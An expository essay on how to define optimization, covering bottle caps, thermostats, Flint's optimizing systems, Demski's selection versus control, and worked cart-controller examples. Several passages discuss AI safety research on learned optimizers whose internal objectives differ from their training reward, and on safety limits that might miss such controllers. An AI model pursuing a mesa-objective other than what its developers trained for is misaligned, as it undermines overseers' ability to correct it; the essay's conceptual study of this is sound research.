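Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* summarizes his framework. At the lowest level, trials are "blind", meaning that they are produced without foreknowledge of what they will find. Bad trials disappear, and the good ones that remain can serve as a "vicarious selector", which screens new trials before the environment does. For example, a mouse that remembers which berries made it ill can avoid them without eating them again. Vicarious selectors can themselves vary and be selected by others at a higher level, which produces a nested hierarchy.

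In these terms, the student's knowledge of calculus is a vicarious selector that eliminates every value of w except 2.4 before she tries any. Mathematicians acquired that knowledge by proposing ideas and discarding those that failed. Even gradient descent has such a selector, the sign of the derivative. It rules out a first step down to −1.2 in favor of one up to 1.2 before either is tried, so the method's trials are not blind in Campbell's sense.

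But the table stores answers, whereas calculus stores a method, together with a proof that covers readings nobody has taken. Someone may have compared 2.4 with 2.5 to fill in the table's entry for these readings. If selection produced the calculus method, the selection was among ideas about functions, without anyone needing to compare two values of w. Newell and Simon similarly suggested that the solver of the checkerboard problem had shifted the search from coverings to representations.

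According to Sourbut, some of this selecting may still happen when a person chooses a method. Someone who solves a least-squares problem notices what kind of problem it is, recalls matrix inversion, judges that it will work and then applies it. With enough practice, the first method they propose is good enough. But they might have judged that the problem had too many dimensions for inversion and looked for another method. The person evaluates methods before starting the algebra, a step that is missing from a program containing only the formula.

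One can object that Campbell's thesis is true by definition. If trials succeed more often than chance, his defender infers that knowledge guided them and that this knowledge came from earlier trials. If nobody can find those earlier trials, the defender says they must have taken place in someone's head or in the evolution of the brain. No possible case could count against the thesis if "blind" means "unguided by knowledge" and "knowledge" means "what selection has retained".

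A defender can reply that only part of the thesis is a truism, namely that nobody can aim at something they have no information about. The other part, that the information came from trial and selection, is a historical claim that evidence can support or undermine. For example, the manufacturer's records might show that a program tried many values for each entry, or that someone worked out the formula and calculated all 100 entries from it.

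The reply makes the thesis testable but also open to counterexamples. A locksmith who presses a key into wax gets an accurate copy of its shape on the first attempt, with no rejected versions. People may have discovered how to take impressions by trial and error, as a defender could say, but those trials didn't supply the shape of this particular key. Campbell's thesis is therefore more plausible about where methods come from than about everything that they produce.

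Even if the thesis is entirely true, it doesn't justify defining optimization by selection. Grid search, algebra and the printed table would all result from earlier selection, so a definition based on their origins couldn't distinguish them and would make even the table an optimizer.

Outer selection can still matter when a direct method is used. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes two-level systems in which a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or death, trains and constrains a fast inner one. The inner process may use a neural network or linear programming, and it may be misguided. Suppose a company makes spring scales and sets w by solving the student's equation. This minimizes squared error, but it doesn't show that customers care about squared error. If they care about something else, the company may lose them however exact its solution is, so the market still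 tests the choice of objective.

### When there is an equation to solve

The student could avoid comparing candidates because she had a formula for the error and could solve the resulting equation. LibreTexts' *Single-Dimension Continuous Optimization* recommends setting the derivative to zero as a reasonable first method when the function is known and continuous. It also warns that there may be several flat points, some of them maxima, or none if the range is limited. If the student's spring could only have a w between 0 and 2, for example, the best value would be 2, where the error curve is still falling.

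When a function has several flat points, solving the equation still leaves some candidates to compare. For example, 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² is flat at w = −1, 0 and 2, where its values are −5, 0 and −32. Algebra reduces infinitely many candidates to these three. The curvature rules out 0, which is a local maximum, but one still has to compare the values at −1 and 2 to find that the minimum is at 2.

Sometimes the equation exists but is awkward to solve. A worked exercise, *Example 1*, minimizes (w⁴ + w² + 10w)/10. Setting the derivative to zero gives a cubic equation, whose exact solution is a difference of two cube roots, about −1.235. Computers often calculate such roots by successive approximation, so even a direct solution may involve iteration. The exercise then uses gradient descent to get a close approximation, noting that the analytical approach is impossible in many circumstances. For example,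 the derivative of a sixth-degree polynomial has degree five, and no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation.

A small change to the student's objective has a similar effect. Suppose she adds up the sizes of the differences instead of their squares, so that the error is |2 − w| + |5 − 2w|. This curve consists of straight pieces that meet at corners, and it has no flat point, so her third method fails. The grid still works with a new scoring rule, and it happens to give the exact answer, 2.5. She can still take a shortcut if she notices that the minimum must lie at a corner. The corners are at 2 and 2.5, with errors of 1 and 0.5, so she has only two candidates to compare.

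All these shortcuts depend on knowing something about the objective. On a combination lock, a wrong guess rules out only that one code, so someone who doesn't know the code has no equation to solve and can only keep trying.

In an intermediate case, the student can't see the formula but can enter values of w into a machine that returns the squared error. If she knows nothing about the function, no finite number of results can guarantee that she has found the minimum. If she knows that it is quadratic, three results are enough. She enters 0, 1 and 2 and gets 29, 10 and 1. Only one quadratic fits these numbers, 5w² − 24w + 29, and setting its derivative to zero gives 2.4. She used the three evaluations to identify the function, then calculated an answer she had never evaluated. A process that returned the best candidate it had evaluated, as Vendrov's definition requires, would have returned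 2.

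## Bottle caps, thermostats and balls in bowls: definitions by structure and by behaviour

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used a bottle cap as a counterexample to a common definition of optimization. (He credited Demski with the idea.) On that definition, a system optimizes for an outcome to the extent that the outcome does much better than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The cap easily passes this test, because without it, or with a hole in it, the water in the bottle would eventually evaporate or spill. Yet few people would call the cap an optimizer. Filan described it as a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay inside.

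Yudkowsky's account can exclude the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any description in terms of goals. Filan accepted this but was uneasy about it. He thought a program that pursues a goal imperfectly, in complicated ways, should still count as an optimizer, even if anyone could predict its behaviour from its source code without referring to goals.

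This reply does not apply to his second example, the liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. If Filan's liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would die, stop earning and have much less money in the bank. It is also hard to imagine his liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. The test therefore implies that his liver optimizes his bank balance. Filan thought it more accurate to say that the liver breaks down metabolites and makes proteins and digestive chemicals, even though this describes its behaviour less precisely.

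The test can also miss real optimizers, as Filan argued later in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Frankfurt cases are thought experiments against the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Filan adapted them to describe optimizers whose absence would make no difference. Suppose a greenhouse has two heating controllers, and the spare switches on only if the main one fails. The main controller keeps the greenhouse at 20 °C all winter, but the spare would have done the same, so the main controller fails the test.

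### Optimized and optimizing

One commenter on Filan's original post thought the definition needed only a small change. Optimizers produced both the cap and the liver, so perhaps a system that passes the test is "downstream from an optimizer" of the outcome. Filan replied that this would wrongly place natural selection downstream from someone who wanted hotels, since there would be no Holiday Inns without it. The commenter then required the system to be a causal effect of the optimizer. This excludes natural selection, which began long before anyone planned a hotel. Whether it excludes the liver is less clear, because a man who wants an income also has a reason to keep his liver healthy.

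Hubinger and colleagues separate a system's purpose, which is what something else optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but not every one has a goal. Their definition of an optimizer has three parts:

- The system searches internally. The cap's designer searched among possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle, but that search took place outside the cap. The designer optimized the cap, and the cap optimizes nothing.
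- It searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies. Planning programs meet this condition because they search through plans. Learning algorithms meet it because they search through possible settings of a model's parameters.
- It looks for options that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. A household thermostat does represent its target temperature, but it compares no options, so it still isn't an optimizer. *Selection vs Control* adds that a more complex controller could link its sensors to its responses in so many ways that no single part represents the target.

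The same distinction applies to neural networks. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not generally optimize anything when it labels a picture. By contrast, TreeQN, a game-playing network that Hubinger and colleagues cite, searches a tree of predicted future states as part of its calculation. Its designers built the search in, and Hubinger and colleagues thought training might produce something similar in a network without built-in search.

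The definition does not depend on how a system behaves, because one can write an objective to fit any behaviour. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but an observer learns nothing by attributing that objective to it. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour the behavioral objective, and the one a learned optimizer uses in its search the mesa-objective. They expect the behavioral objective to be more informative when a system searches, since the search systematically picks outputs that serve the mesa-objective.

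Their treatment of living things is more controversial. On their account, plants follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance and are not trying to achieve anything, whereas human brains also run their own optimization. This is why a person can decide not to have children, which may serve the person's objectives but scores badly by evolution's. Demski objected that a definition excluding both plants and bottle caps leaves out something much more powerful than a cap. A plant achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings, even if no part of it represents a target.

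### Reasons for looking inside

Filan worried that programmers might create a learned optimizer without realizing it. He wanted a definition that people could check against the source code without running the program, since one purpose of the definition is to help them avoid running dangerous systems. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

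Hubinger gave a different reason when Filan interviewed him on AXRP. He wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training reduces a model's error, which depends on its behaviour. But a training method also has inductive biases, tendencies to produce some models over others that fit the data equally well. These biases act on a model's internals, for example by favouring simple algorithms. To tell whether they favour optimizers, researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is.

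Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly for behaviour, so it might be easier to predict that a trained model will behave as if it were optimizing the training objective, whatever its internal structure. Hubinger agreed about what gradient descent selects for, but answered that a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective and a model made up of heuristics can give the same answers throughout training and then behave very differently in a new situation.

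This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour in training, but a behavioural definition could still distinguish the two models by what they do in new situations. In practice, somebody would have to put the models in those situations to find out, which Filan hoped to avoid.

In the discussion under *Selection vs Control*, a coauthor of the 2019 paper gave another reason for restricting the definition to systems that search. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) always acts as a controller of something, so if every controller counted as an optimizer, it would be hard to describe a trained agent that wasn't one. The coauthor still wanted a distinction based purely on behaviour, because behaviour causes the harm, but said the team had not managed to find one. Another commenter had become unsure how much internal structure reveals about behaviour, since a robot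 built to think in one way can emulate a robot built to think in another.

### Flint's definition

A commenter on Filan's post illustrated a possible behavioural distinction by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms to help it. On a shelf, this cap and an ordinary one both stay on. But the superintelligent cap stays on in a much wider range of circumstances, including when people try to remove it.

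In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint also defines optimization by what happens across a range of circumstances. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a wide set of starting states into a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. The system includes the surroundings, so a thermostat counts as one system with its heater and the room. The definition therefore doesn't require deciding where the optimizer ends and its environment begins, or what would have happened without the optimizer.

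| System | Target states | Starting states that lead there | Effect of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle with its cap on | Water in the bottle | Only those with the water already inside | Spilled water stays spilled |
| Cold room with a heater and a thermostat | About 20 °C | Any temperature from which the heater can warm the room | After someone opens and closes a window, the heater warms the room again |
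| Ball in a bowl | Ball at rest at the bottom | Any point inside the bowl | After a nudge, the ball rolls back |
| Program that finds √2 by gradient descent | A number very close to 1.414 | Any number between 0 and 2, if the steps are small enough | Later steps correct a wrong value |

The cap withstands some disturbances, since the water stays in if someone knocks the bottle over, but it doesn't meet the definition because nothing brings the water in from a wider set of states. The definition also excludes Filan's liver. If a thief takes £1,000 from his account, his liver goes on working exactly as before. Filan may earn the money back, but the system that recovers includes Filan, his employer and his bank, with the liver as only one part.

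Flint's example of a square root program shows both parts of the definition when worked through with numbers. Suppose the program finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, each step replaces x with x − 0.2x(x² − 2). Starting from 1, the program produces 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If a memory fault changes the 1.39 to 1.7, the next step gives 1.40 and the program continues towards the answer. But not every starting point works. From 4, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the program never settles.

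Both definitions exclude the bottle cap, and both include this program if gradient descent counts as search. They differ on thermostats and plants. A thermostat meets Flint's definition without comparing options, and Flint also gives a growing tree as an example of an optimizing system.

### Is the ball an optimizer?

A ball in a bowl also meets Flint's definition, although it doesn't represent an objective or compare routes to the bottom. Gravity pulls it down and friction eventually stops it. Including the ball will seem odd to anyone who wants a definition to pick out dangerous programs.

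One response is to treat optimization as a matter of degree. A system is a stronger optimizer if it can reach its target from more starting states and despite more obstacles. A dent in the side of the bowl can trap the ball, whereas a hungry mouse would climb out of the dent to reach a crumb at the bottom, and could also reach it from outside the bowl. On this view the ball is a very weak optimizer, and counting it as one does little harm.

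Flint described optimizing systems as a larger class that contains the goal-directed agents. But some goal-directed agents may fall outside it, because a system can be bad at achieving its goal. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster is trying to win, but she loses whatever position they start from. She and the board do not tend towards positions in which she has won, so they are not an optimizing system with that target.

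### How small is small?

Another difficulty is that the definition doesn't specify how small the target must be. A commenter on Demski's post, who otherwise favoured Flint's approach, asked whether a system would still qualify if its target had only one state fewer than the whole space. They also wondered whether the ratio between the sizes of the two sets should be used as some measure of optimizing power.

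That would again require choosing a baseline, as the counting measure does. Suppose the bowl has a radius of 15 cm and the ball comes to rest within half a centimetre of the centre. Seen from above, the target is 1/900 of the bowl's area, or 9.8 bits. Measured by distance from the centre, it is 1/30 of the range, or 4.9 bits, and the ball's motion gives no reason to prefer either figure.

### A solver with no starting point

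The program that solves for the best line in one step doesn't make a series of guesses, so it may have no initial point to compare its answer with. The commenter under Demski's post made this point as part of an objection to Flint's definition.

The defender of Flint's approach asked why the computer's initial state couldn't serve as the starting point, since the computer still passes through a series of states as it runs the program. The commenter answered that this initial state may not belong to any space that contains the target. Flint's definition requires the target to be a smaller part of the starting set, but if the initial state lies outside any such space, the two sets have no states in common.

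One could repair this by adding the finished states to the starting set, because a computer that has already printed the right answer only needs to stay as it is. The starting set then contains the target, and the program moves into the target from every other state in the set. But a program that prints 2.4 regardless of the data would also pass whenever 2.4 happened to be the right answer.

The requirement about disturbances is a more serious obstacle for the one-step solver. If a fault changes an intermediate result, the solver prints a wrong answer and stops. Gradient descent would correct a similar fault in its current value, though not a fault in the data. Adding a feedback loop that checks the answer and restarts the solver if the check fails would make the solver more robust, but the original calculation would be no better at finding the line. Flint's definition therefore distinguishes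 between two programs that give equally good answers when nothing goes wrong. That is reasonable if optimization means robustly reaching a target, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks solving for the minimum is already optimization.

### Searching with the wrong map

Another participant disputed that internal search is a special case of optimizing in Flint's sense, because a search takes place within a system's model of the world. If the model is false, the system may search for good plans and still fail to optimize anything in its surroundings. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route to the station but is using a map of a different city. She compares five routes, chooses the shortest and follows its turns without looking at the street signs. Where she ends up depends on where she started, and it is unlikely to be the station.

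A false model doesn't always have this effect. If her map were accurate except that it showed the station where it stood ten years ago, she would reliably reach the old site from anywhere in the city. She and her car would then be an optimizing system with the wrong target.

The defender of Flint's approach replied that their suggestion probably holds for a search that converges, if one looks at the state of the program itself. As the search runs, the variables that store its best option move reliably towards a good value, at least by the program's own standard. Similarly, the driver's notes end up with the shortest of her five routes at the top even if the map is of another city. The other participant thought this redrew the system's boundary, and the defender admitted that it might not be what anyone wants from the definition. A later summary, *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different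 types of “space of possibilities”*, accepts internal search under Flint's definition only by assuming that the system's map matches its environment. Hubinger and colleagues' definition counts the driver as an optimizer whichever map she uses, because it depends only on how she chooses a route.

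## Steering a cart or a missile: a controller with a model and no search

The driver with a map of the wrong city chooses well among the options in her model but does badly in the world. Demski's distinction between selection and control separates choosing well within a model from doing well in the world. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile.

Suppose a missile flies at 500 metres per second. Its target is 3,000 metres to the north and is flying east at 300 metres per second. If the missile moves east as fast as the target, it has 400 metres per second left for moving north, because 300² + 400² = 500². It should fly about 37 degrees east of north, and it will hit the target after 7.5 seconds. The guidance computer can calculate this heading from the target's position and velocity without comparing alternative headings. If the target turns, the sensors pick up the new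 velocity and the computer repeats the calculation.

The target's position and velocity, stored in the missile's computer, are a simple internal model. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but he guessed that any planning they do uses explicit formulae. If he is right, a missile doesn't count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it doesn't search, even though it can calculate how to reach an objective represented in its model.

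Demski contrasts the missile with simulated annealing, a method that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores the result. Simulated annealing can try any option in the search space and then move on to another, and only its final output matters. The missile flies only one path. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on Demski's, imagines finding the target by selection instead, using a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back. The user could visit a thousand wrong places and lose nothing, whereas a missile that flies past its target may not get another chance.

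This makes it harder to say how strongly a missile optimizes. With simulated annealing, the options and the scoring rule are explicit, so an observer can compare the program's output with a randomly chosen option. The alternatives to the missile's path are flights that never happened, so the observer faces the same baseline problem as with Altair's car. The observer may also have to infer what the missile is for, since a controller need not contain a scoring rule.

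### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski asked at what point a powerful controller becomes an agent, and went through a series of increasingly sophisticated systems.

| System | How it works | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | It stays in place, with no meaningful sensors or actuators | No |
| Thermostat | It corrects the temperature when a sensor shows that it is off | No |
| Plant | It works like a very complex thermostat, with no apparent explicit target | No |
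| Guided missile | It tracks its target in a simple model and calculates a course | Probably not |
| Chess program | It considers a great many moves and evaluates each one | Yes |

The chess program belongs to both clusters. It is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski wrote that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make the controller very powerful. He thought such a system is clearly agent-like, but that systems become agent-like somewhere before this stage. He also thought someone might invent a measure of "control power" that scores bottle caps very low and complicated feedback systems high, even if those systems don't search. A commenter later objected that a bottle cap is arguably a feedback controller too, because it pushes back on the contents as hard as they push on it, until it breaks.

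Control can also be nested inside search. Engineers often use a search to design a controller, for instance by training a robot's neural network in a physics simulation. A good search program also has to control its own progress by choosing carefully which option to evaluate next, because each evaluation uses computing time that it can't get back. If each evaluation takes enough computing time, it can be worth planning a series of tests in advance, as a scientist plans experiments.

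### Four attempts to draw the line

Demski had no formal definition of either cluster, so he tried out several criteria and looked for examples that broke them.

The quality of the feedback does not cleanly separate selection from control. A typical search can evaluate any option exactly and is difficult only because there are so many options, whereas nobody knows the full outcome of a missile's flight until it is too late to change it. But Demski also counts neural network training and chess programs as selection, even though training usually estimates the error from a sample of the data, and a chess program relies on rough evaluations because calculating the exact value of a move would take far too long. And a thermostat with perfect information about the temperature would still be a controller.

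Another criterion is whether early choices affect later ones. When a missile turns left, some places move out of its reach, while scoring one candidate in a search doesn't change the others. Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines, one of which pays out £1 on 60% of plays and the other on 40%, and she doesn't know which is which. Her plays never change the odds, so by this criterion she is selecting. But if she plays each machine 20 times to find out, she can expect to win £4 less than if she had played the better one throughout. Demski calls her task control because every choice counts, including those she makes only to learn something.

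That led Demski to compare selection with offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and control with online algorithms, where every output matters. Engineers don't mind if a network performs badly for millions of training steps, but they wouldn't want to train it from scratch on a website customers are using. Demski thought this was the best definition so far, but he gave evolution as a counterexample. He regarded it as obviously a selection process, even though it looks more like an online algorithm.

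Two readers doubted that natural selection was clearly a case of selection. One of them, commenting on *Selection vs Control*, checked it against Demski's own list of features. The reader agreed that natural selection gets direct feedback on each organism, but argued that it can only modify organisms that already exist, that their success depends on earlier results because other organisms make up much of their environment, and that the current output matters rather than a final one. If these readers are right, Demski's only counterexample to the comparison with offline and online algorithms fails. But he also had another reservation, because the difference felt to him more like the one between a map and the territory.

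The remaining criterion is whether the description concerns the inside or the outside of a system. Calling something a selection process implies that it contains options, tries them and evaluates them, while calling it a controller implies only that it does its job. However, one can describe either kind of system either way. Engineers who test a trained network on new data judge the single output of a selection process (training) by how well it does in the world, as they would judge a missile. Decision theorists do the reverse when they describe a controller as having beliefs, goals and plans, which treats its problem as finding the best option, even if the controller has no such parts. Understanding a chess program takes both views, the outside one for its results against an opponent and the inside one for its search through possible moves. Demski concluded that selection and control may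 be two types of analysis rather than two types of object, though he was still somewhat confused about the issue.

### Three controllers for a cart

Comparing several controllers that do the same job makes it easier to see what depends on search and what depends on having a model. A cart stands on a straight track, x metres from a mark. At each step a motor pushes it by u metres, so its new position is x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows with both the distance from the mark and the size of the push. From 10 metres away, a push of −10 would bring the cart to the mark in one step, for a total penalty of 100 + 100 = 200, but a more gradual approach gives a lower total.

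One can calculate the best push. If the starting distance doubles, every push and every later distance in the best plan doubles too, and the cost quadruples. The lowest total cost from position x is therefore Px², for some number P. After a push of u, the lowest remaining cost is P(x + u)², so the best push minimizes

x² + u² + P(x + u)².

The derivative with respect to u is zero when u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this into the expression and setting the result equal to Px² gives P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the best rule is u = −0.618x. A cart that starts at 10 moves to 3.82, 1.46, 0.56 and so on, at a total cost of 161.8.

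An engineer could build the controller in three ways:

- A fixed-rule controller stores only the number 0.618. It multiplies the cart's position by this number and pushes in the opposite direction.
- An equation-solving controller stores a model of how pushes move the cart, together with the formula for the cost. At every step it solves the equation afresh.
- A simulating controller stores the same model and cost formula but tries out pushes in simulation. It considers every pair of successive pushes between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.1, which makes 40,401 pairs. It makes the first push of the cheapest pair and then starts again.

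From position 10, the pair of pushes with the lowest cost is −6 and −2, so the simulating controller moves the cart to 4. The cart then moves to 1.6 and 0.6, and the total cost is about 161.9. The other two controllers behave identically to each other, and the simulating controller differs from them only slightly.

Only the simulating controller is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Flint's definition covers all three carts, because each returns to the mark after someone knocks it away. The equation-solving controller is a one-shot direct solver with an internal model. It works like the student who fitted her line by setting a derivative to zero, except that it acts on each answer and then solves a new problem.

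### When the pushes reverse

Now suppose someone wires the motor backwards, so that a push of u moves the cart from x to x − u. All three controllers push the cart away from the mark. After one step, an engineer corrects the model in the two controllers that have one, replacing x + u with x − u. The cart's position then develops as follows:

| | Fixed rule | Equation solved afresh | Simulated pushes |
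|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one push, before the correction | 16.18 | 16.18 | 16.0 |
| After two pushes | 26.18 | 6.18 | 6.4 |
| After three pushes | 42.36 | 2.36 | 2.6 |
| After four pushes | 68.54 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

The cart with the fixed rule runs away, while the other two recover. They recover because they calculate their pushes from a model that the engineer can correct. Search isn't necessary, since the equation-solving controller recovers just as well without it. Until somebody corrects the model, or part of the controller learns to, these two carts do no better than the one with the fixed rule.

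The engineer could also rescue the runaway cart by changing its stored number to −0.618, but other faults are harder to fix this way. Suppose the motor loses half its strength, so that a push moves the cart from x to x + u/2. The engineer only has to halve one coefficient in the model, and the equation-solving controller computes a new rule, u = −0.781x. Getting from 0.618 to 0.781 by hand seems to require solving the equation again. Still, the fixed rule copes quite well with the weak motor. From 10 metres away, it brings the cart to the mark at a total cost of about 264, when the lowest possible cost is 256. Because it responds to the cart's actual position at every step, it tolerates a fair amount of error in the assumptions behind it.

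*Optimisation*, an undated post, draws a more general distinction between behaviour that predictions guide towards an outcome and behaviour that a selection process has shaped to achieve it. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system is predictive, and bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics are selective. According to the post, predictive optimizers achieve their goals in new situations, within the limits of their world model, whereas selection produces systems that generalize fairly poorly.

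The controllers with models fit this description, but the fixed rule is harder to classify. According to a footnote in the post, behaviour also counts as predictive if a predicting entity crafted it. The rule would therefore qualify if an engineer had calculated 0.618 from the equation. But another engineer might have found the same number by testing hundreds of values on a real track and keeping the one that performed best, which is selection. The two carts would run away in exactly the same way. So recovery depends on whether the controller itself still has a model, not on whether its maker used one.

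In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether prediction is just selection among hypotheses inside the system. Someone suggested in reply that a predictive optimizer is defined by having beliefs about the outside world as one of its parts, and may or may not also have parts that select. The equation-solving controller is an example with no parts that select.

### Which method is the fallback?

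Demski had argued that a search turns into pure control as options get harder to evaluate. One commenter, who worked with control systems, thought he had this backwards and that people fall back on search when they can't do control theory.

The commenter's example was a hot tub at 60 °F that should be at 102 °F. The heater should stay on while the water is too cold, and no simulated sequence of switching it on and off would do better. Once engineers know where a system is, where it should be and how their actions move it, they have nothing left to search for. A cook with an unfamiliar recipe, by contrast, may have to finish the dish to discover that it had too much of one ingredient from the start.

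Uncertainty doesn't necessarily require a search either. Engineers use Kalman filters to combine noisy measurements into a single best estimate of a system's state, and they can calculate the best filter settings from how noisy the sensors are. The commenter compared searching through simulations to estimating the area under a curve by adding up many small trapezoids. Symbolic integration is harder to learn but often gives the exact area.

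Demski agreed with most of this but thought the commenter overstated the link between search and ignorance. He thought search works best with a good model. Chess is the extreme case, since its rules are fully known and it has no chance or hidden information. Someone who knows little about a situation can't build an optimal controller, but can't set up a good search either. He also thought people add a search when no direct rule solves their control problem, and add a controller to a search when trying options blindly takes too many resources.

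The commenter answered that people who search through simulations are uncertain about how to do the mathematics. That seems to fit chess, where the players know the rules but have no formula for the best move. The commenter also admitted to searching when it was convenient. The day before, an actuator had been overshooting, and the commenter spent about two minutes trying different settings until it worked well, since the analysis would have been extremely tedious. But those trials were on the real machine, so they also provided new information about it, while a simulation provides only what its model already implies.

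Demski was mostly considering what happens when evaluating options becomes a lot of work, while the commenter was considering what happens when analysing the problem takes little work. For the cart, the analysis only requires solving one quadratic equation, and simulating 40,401 pairs of pushes gives a slightly worse result.

A small change to the track can make search useful. Suppose the cart blocks a doorway if it stops between 1 and 2 metres from the mark, which adds 50 to the cost. The lowest total cost is then no longer a fixed multiple of x², so the old equation doesn't apply, and the rule it gave would stop the cart in the doorway at 1.46. The simulating controller only needs the extra cost added to its formula. From 10 it goes to 4, 2 and 0.8, stopping at the edge of the doorway instead of inside it.

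### Search and coherent behaviour

Vlad Mikulik, a coauthor of Hubinger's, defended their paper's focus on selection because he expected systems that search to behave more coherently on unfamiliar inputs. In comments collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he also agreed with Demski that selection and control are two kinds of analysis. He thought they roughly matched the paper's terms "mesa-objective", which describes a trained model as a selector, and "behavioural objective", which describes it as a controller.

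Mikulik had doubts about his argument for selection, because he could imagine a system that behaves coherently across a very broad range of inputs without selecting anything. The cart examples support both the argument and the doubt. The fixed rule fails when the pushes reverse, as he expected of controllers, but the controller that solves equations behaves as coherently as the one that searches.

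Demski's reply described a very similar controller. The paper had argued that training might favour search because a short search program can replace a long list of separate strategies. Demski pointed out that this argument doesn't apply to controllers in general, and he thought a key question was whether a controller with a simple objective can itself be simple. He thought this was possible for controllers, like his missile, that explicitly represent both the world and an objective within it, and for which the best policy needs no search.

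Demski also thought that safety measures aimed at learned optimizers might not work on such controllers. If developers could prevent internal search by limiting how much processing a model can do, the limit might not affect a model that calculates its actions from a formula, because that takes little processing. The worry was hypothetical, since he knew of no technique that reliably eliminates learned optimizers.

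Mikulik expected simple formulae to stop being enough as tasks became more complicated. He would be somewhat surprised, for example, if functions that don't search could represent the best policy for a rocket that has to identify a good target for itself and choose a path that avoids countermeasures. The doorway on the cart's track poses a similar difficulty on a tiny scale. But he also mentioned two apparent counterexamples, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Both did well in fairly complex environments without any search built into their architecture. He doubted that they had learned to search internally but did not rule it out.

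Demski replied by asking whether the fast Fourier transform is search. This fairly complex algorithm splits a signal into its frequencies without comparing candidates, which raises the question of how sophisticated an algorithm can be without searching, and neither of them had an answer.

In a later discussion, Mikulik said he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but he maintained that, whatever the right description is, a trained agent's goals generally differ from the reward used to train it. This applies to the equation-solving controller as much as to the simulating one. If training had given the equation-solving controller the wrong target, it would still accurately calculate the pushes needed to reach that target, and correcting its model of the motor would only make it better at doing so.

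### Searching the map and searching the territory

In 2021, Wentworth proposed replacing the distinction between selection and control with one based on where the options are. A route planner searches in a map, working on things in a model. A thermostat or a heat-seeking missile searches in the territory, working on the world itself. He used "search" to mean much more than comparing candidates, and his examples of search in the territory include water flowing downhill.

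The same algorithm can work on objects directly or on recorded measurements of them. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. She can pick up the rocks one by one, use a balance to rule out any that are heavier than the reference weight, and compare each of the others with the best rock so far. Or she can weigh all the rocks first, enter the results in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons between numbers. She then has to find the chosen rock in the pile, which could take time if she hasn't labelled the rocks.

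Making the spreadsheet takes extra work, but she can do it before she knows the reference weight, and she can use it again for other tasks, such as finding a set of rocks that together weigh 20 kg. Wentworth therefore calls a map a capital investment. The balance requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't matter whether a scale drifts or somebody mistypes a number. He adds that many feedback controllers work well even when the engineers' model of the system isn't quite right, as the cart with the fixed rule does when its motor is weak.

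This distinction groups the equation-solving controller with the simulating one, because both find a push in a model before making it in the world. Grouping controllers by how many candidates they consider would instead put the equation-solving controller with the fixed rule. Wentworth also mentions that an optimal controller might minimize an objective under some model without representing the model, as the fixed rule does. He suggests that search in a map seems more agent-like because maps generalize, and links this to a theorem about when a good regulator needs a model.

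His distinction also separates cases that Demski groups together. Evolution is selection for Demski, but it works on living organisms, not on a model of them. A commenter under Demski's post described YouTube in a similar way. In the 1990s, studios carefully controlled the production of a small number of films and programmes, and audience reactions took months or years to influence what they made next. On YouTube, people make thousands of videos, and an algorithm selects among the finished ones using direct feedback from viewers.

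One reader objected that a spreadsheet is as physical as a pile of rocks, so the only difference is where the information is stored. Another noted that a mapmaker must decide what to put in the map, and a list of weights is useless if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock. The carts' models have a similar limitation. An engineer can change a coefficient when the motor weakens or reverses, but if the track starts to tilt, the model needs an extra term that nobody thought to include.

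### Goals without a score

Both controllers with a model also contain a formula that assigns a penalty to every position and push. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that the goals of intelligent agents may not take this form. He proposed thinking of a goal as a goal-model, which represents how the agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the agent thinks the world is. He called the idea fairly undeveloped, since he didn't know exactly what a world-model is either.

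Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to any state of the world, but it typically depends on a few simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. An architect's goal-model of a great cathedral may include a detailed idea of how all its parts should fit together. She may not be able to say how far some other cathedral falls short of this ideal, or how she would trade a chance of getting one building for a chance of getting another, but she can still move in whatever direction seems to bring her closer to her ideal.

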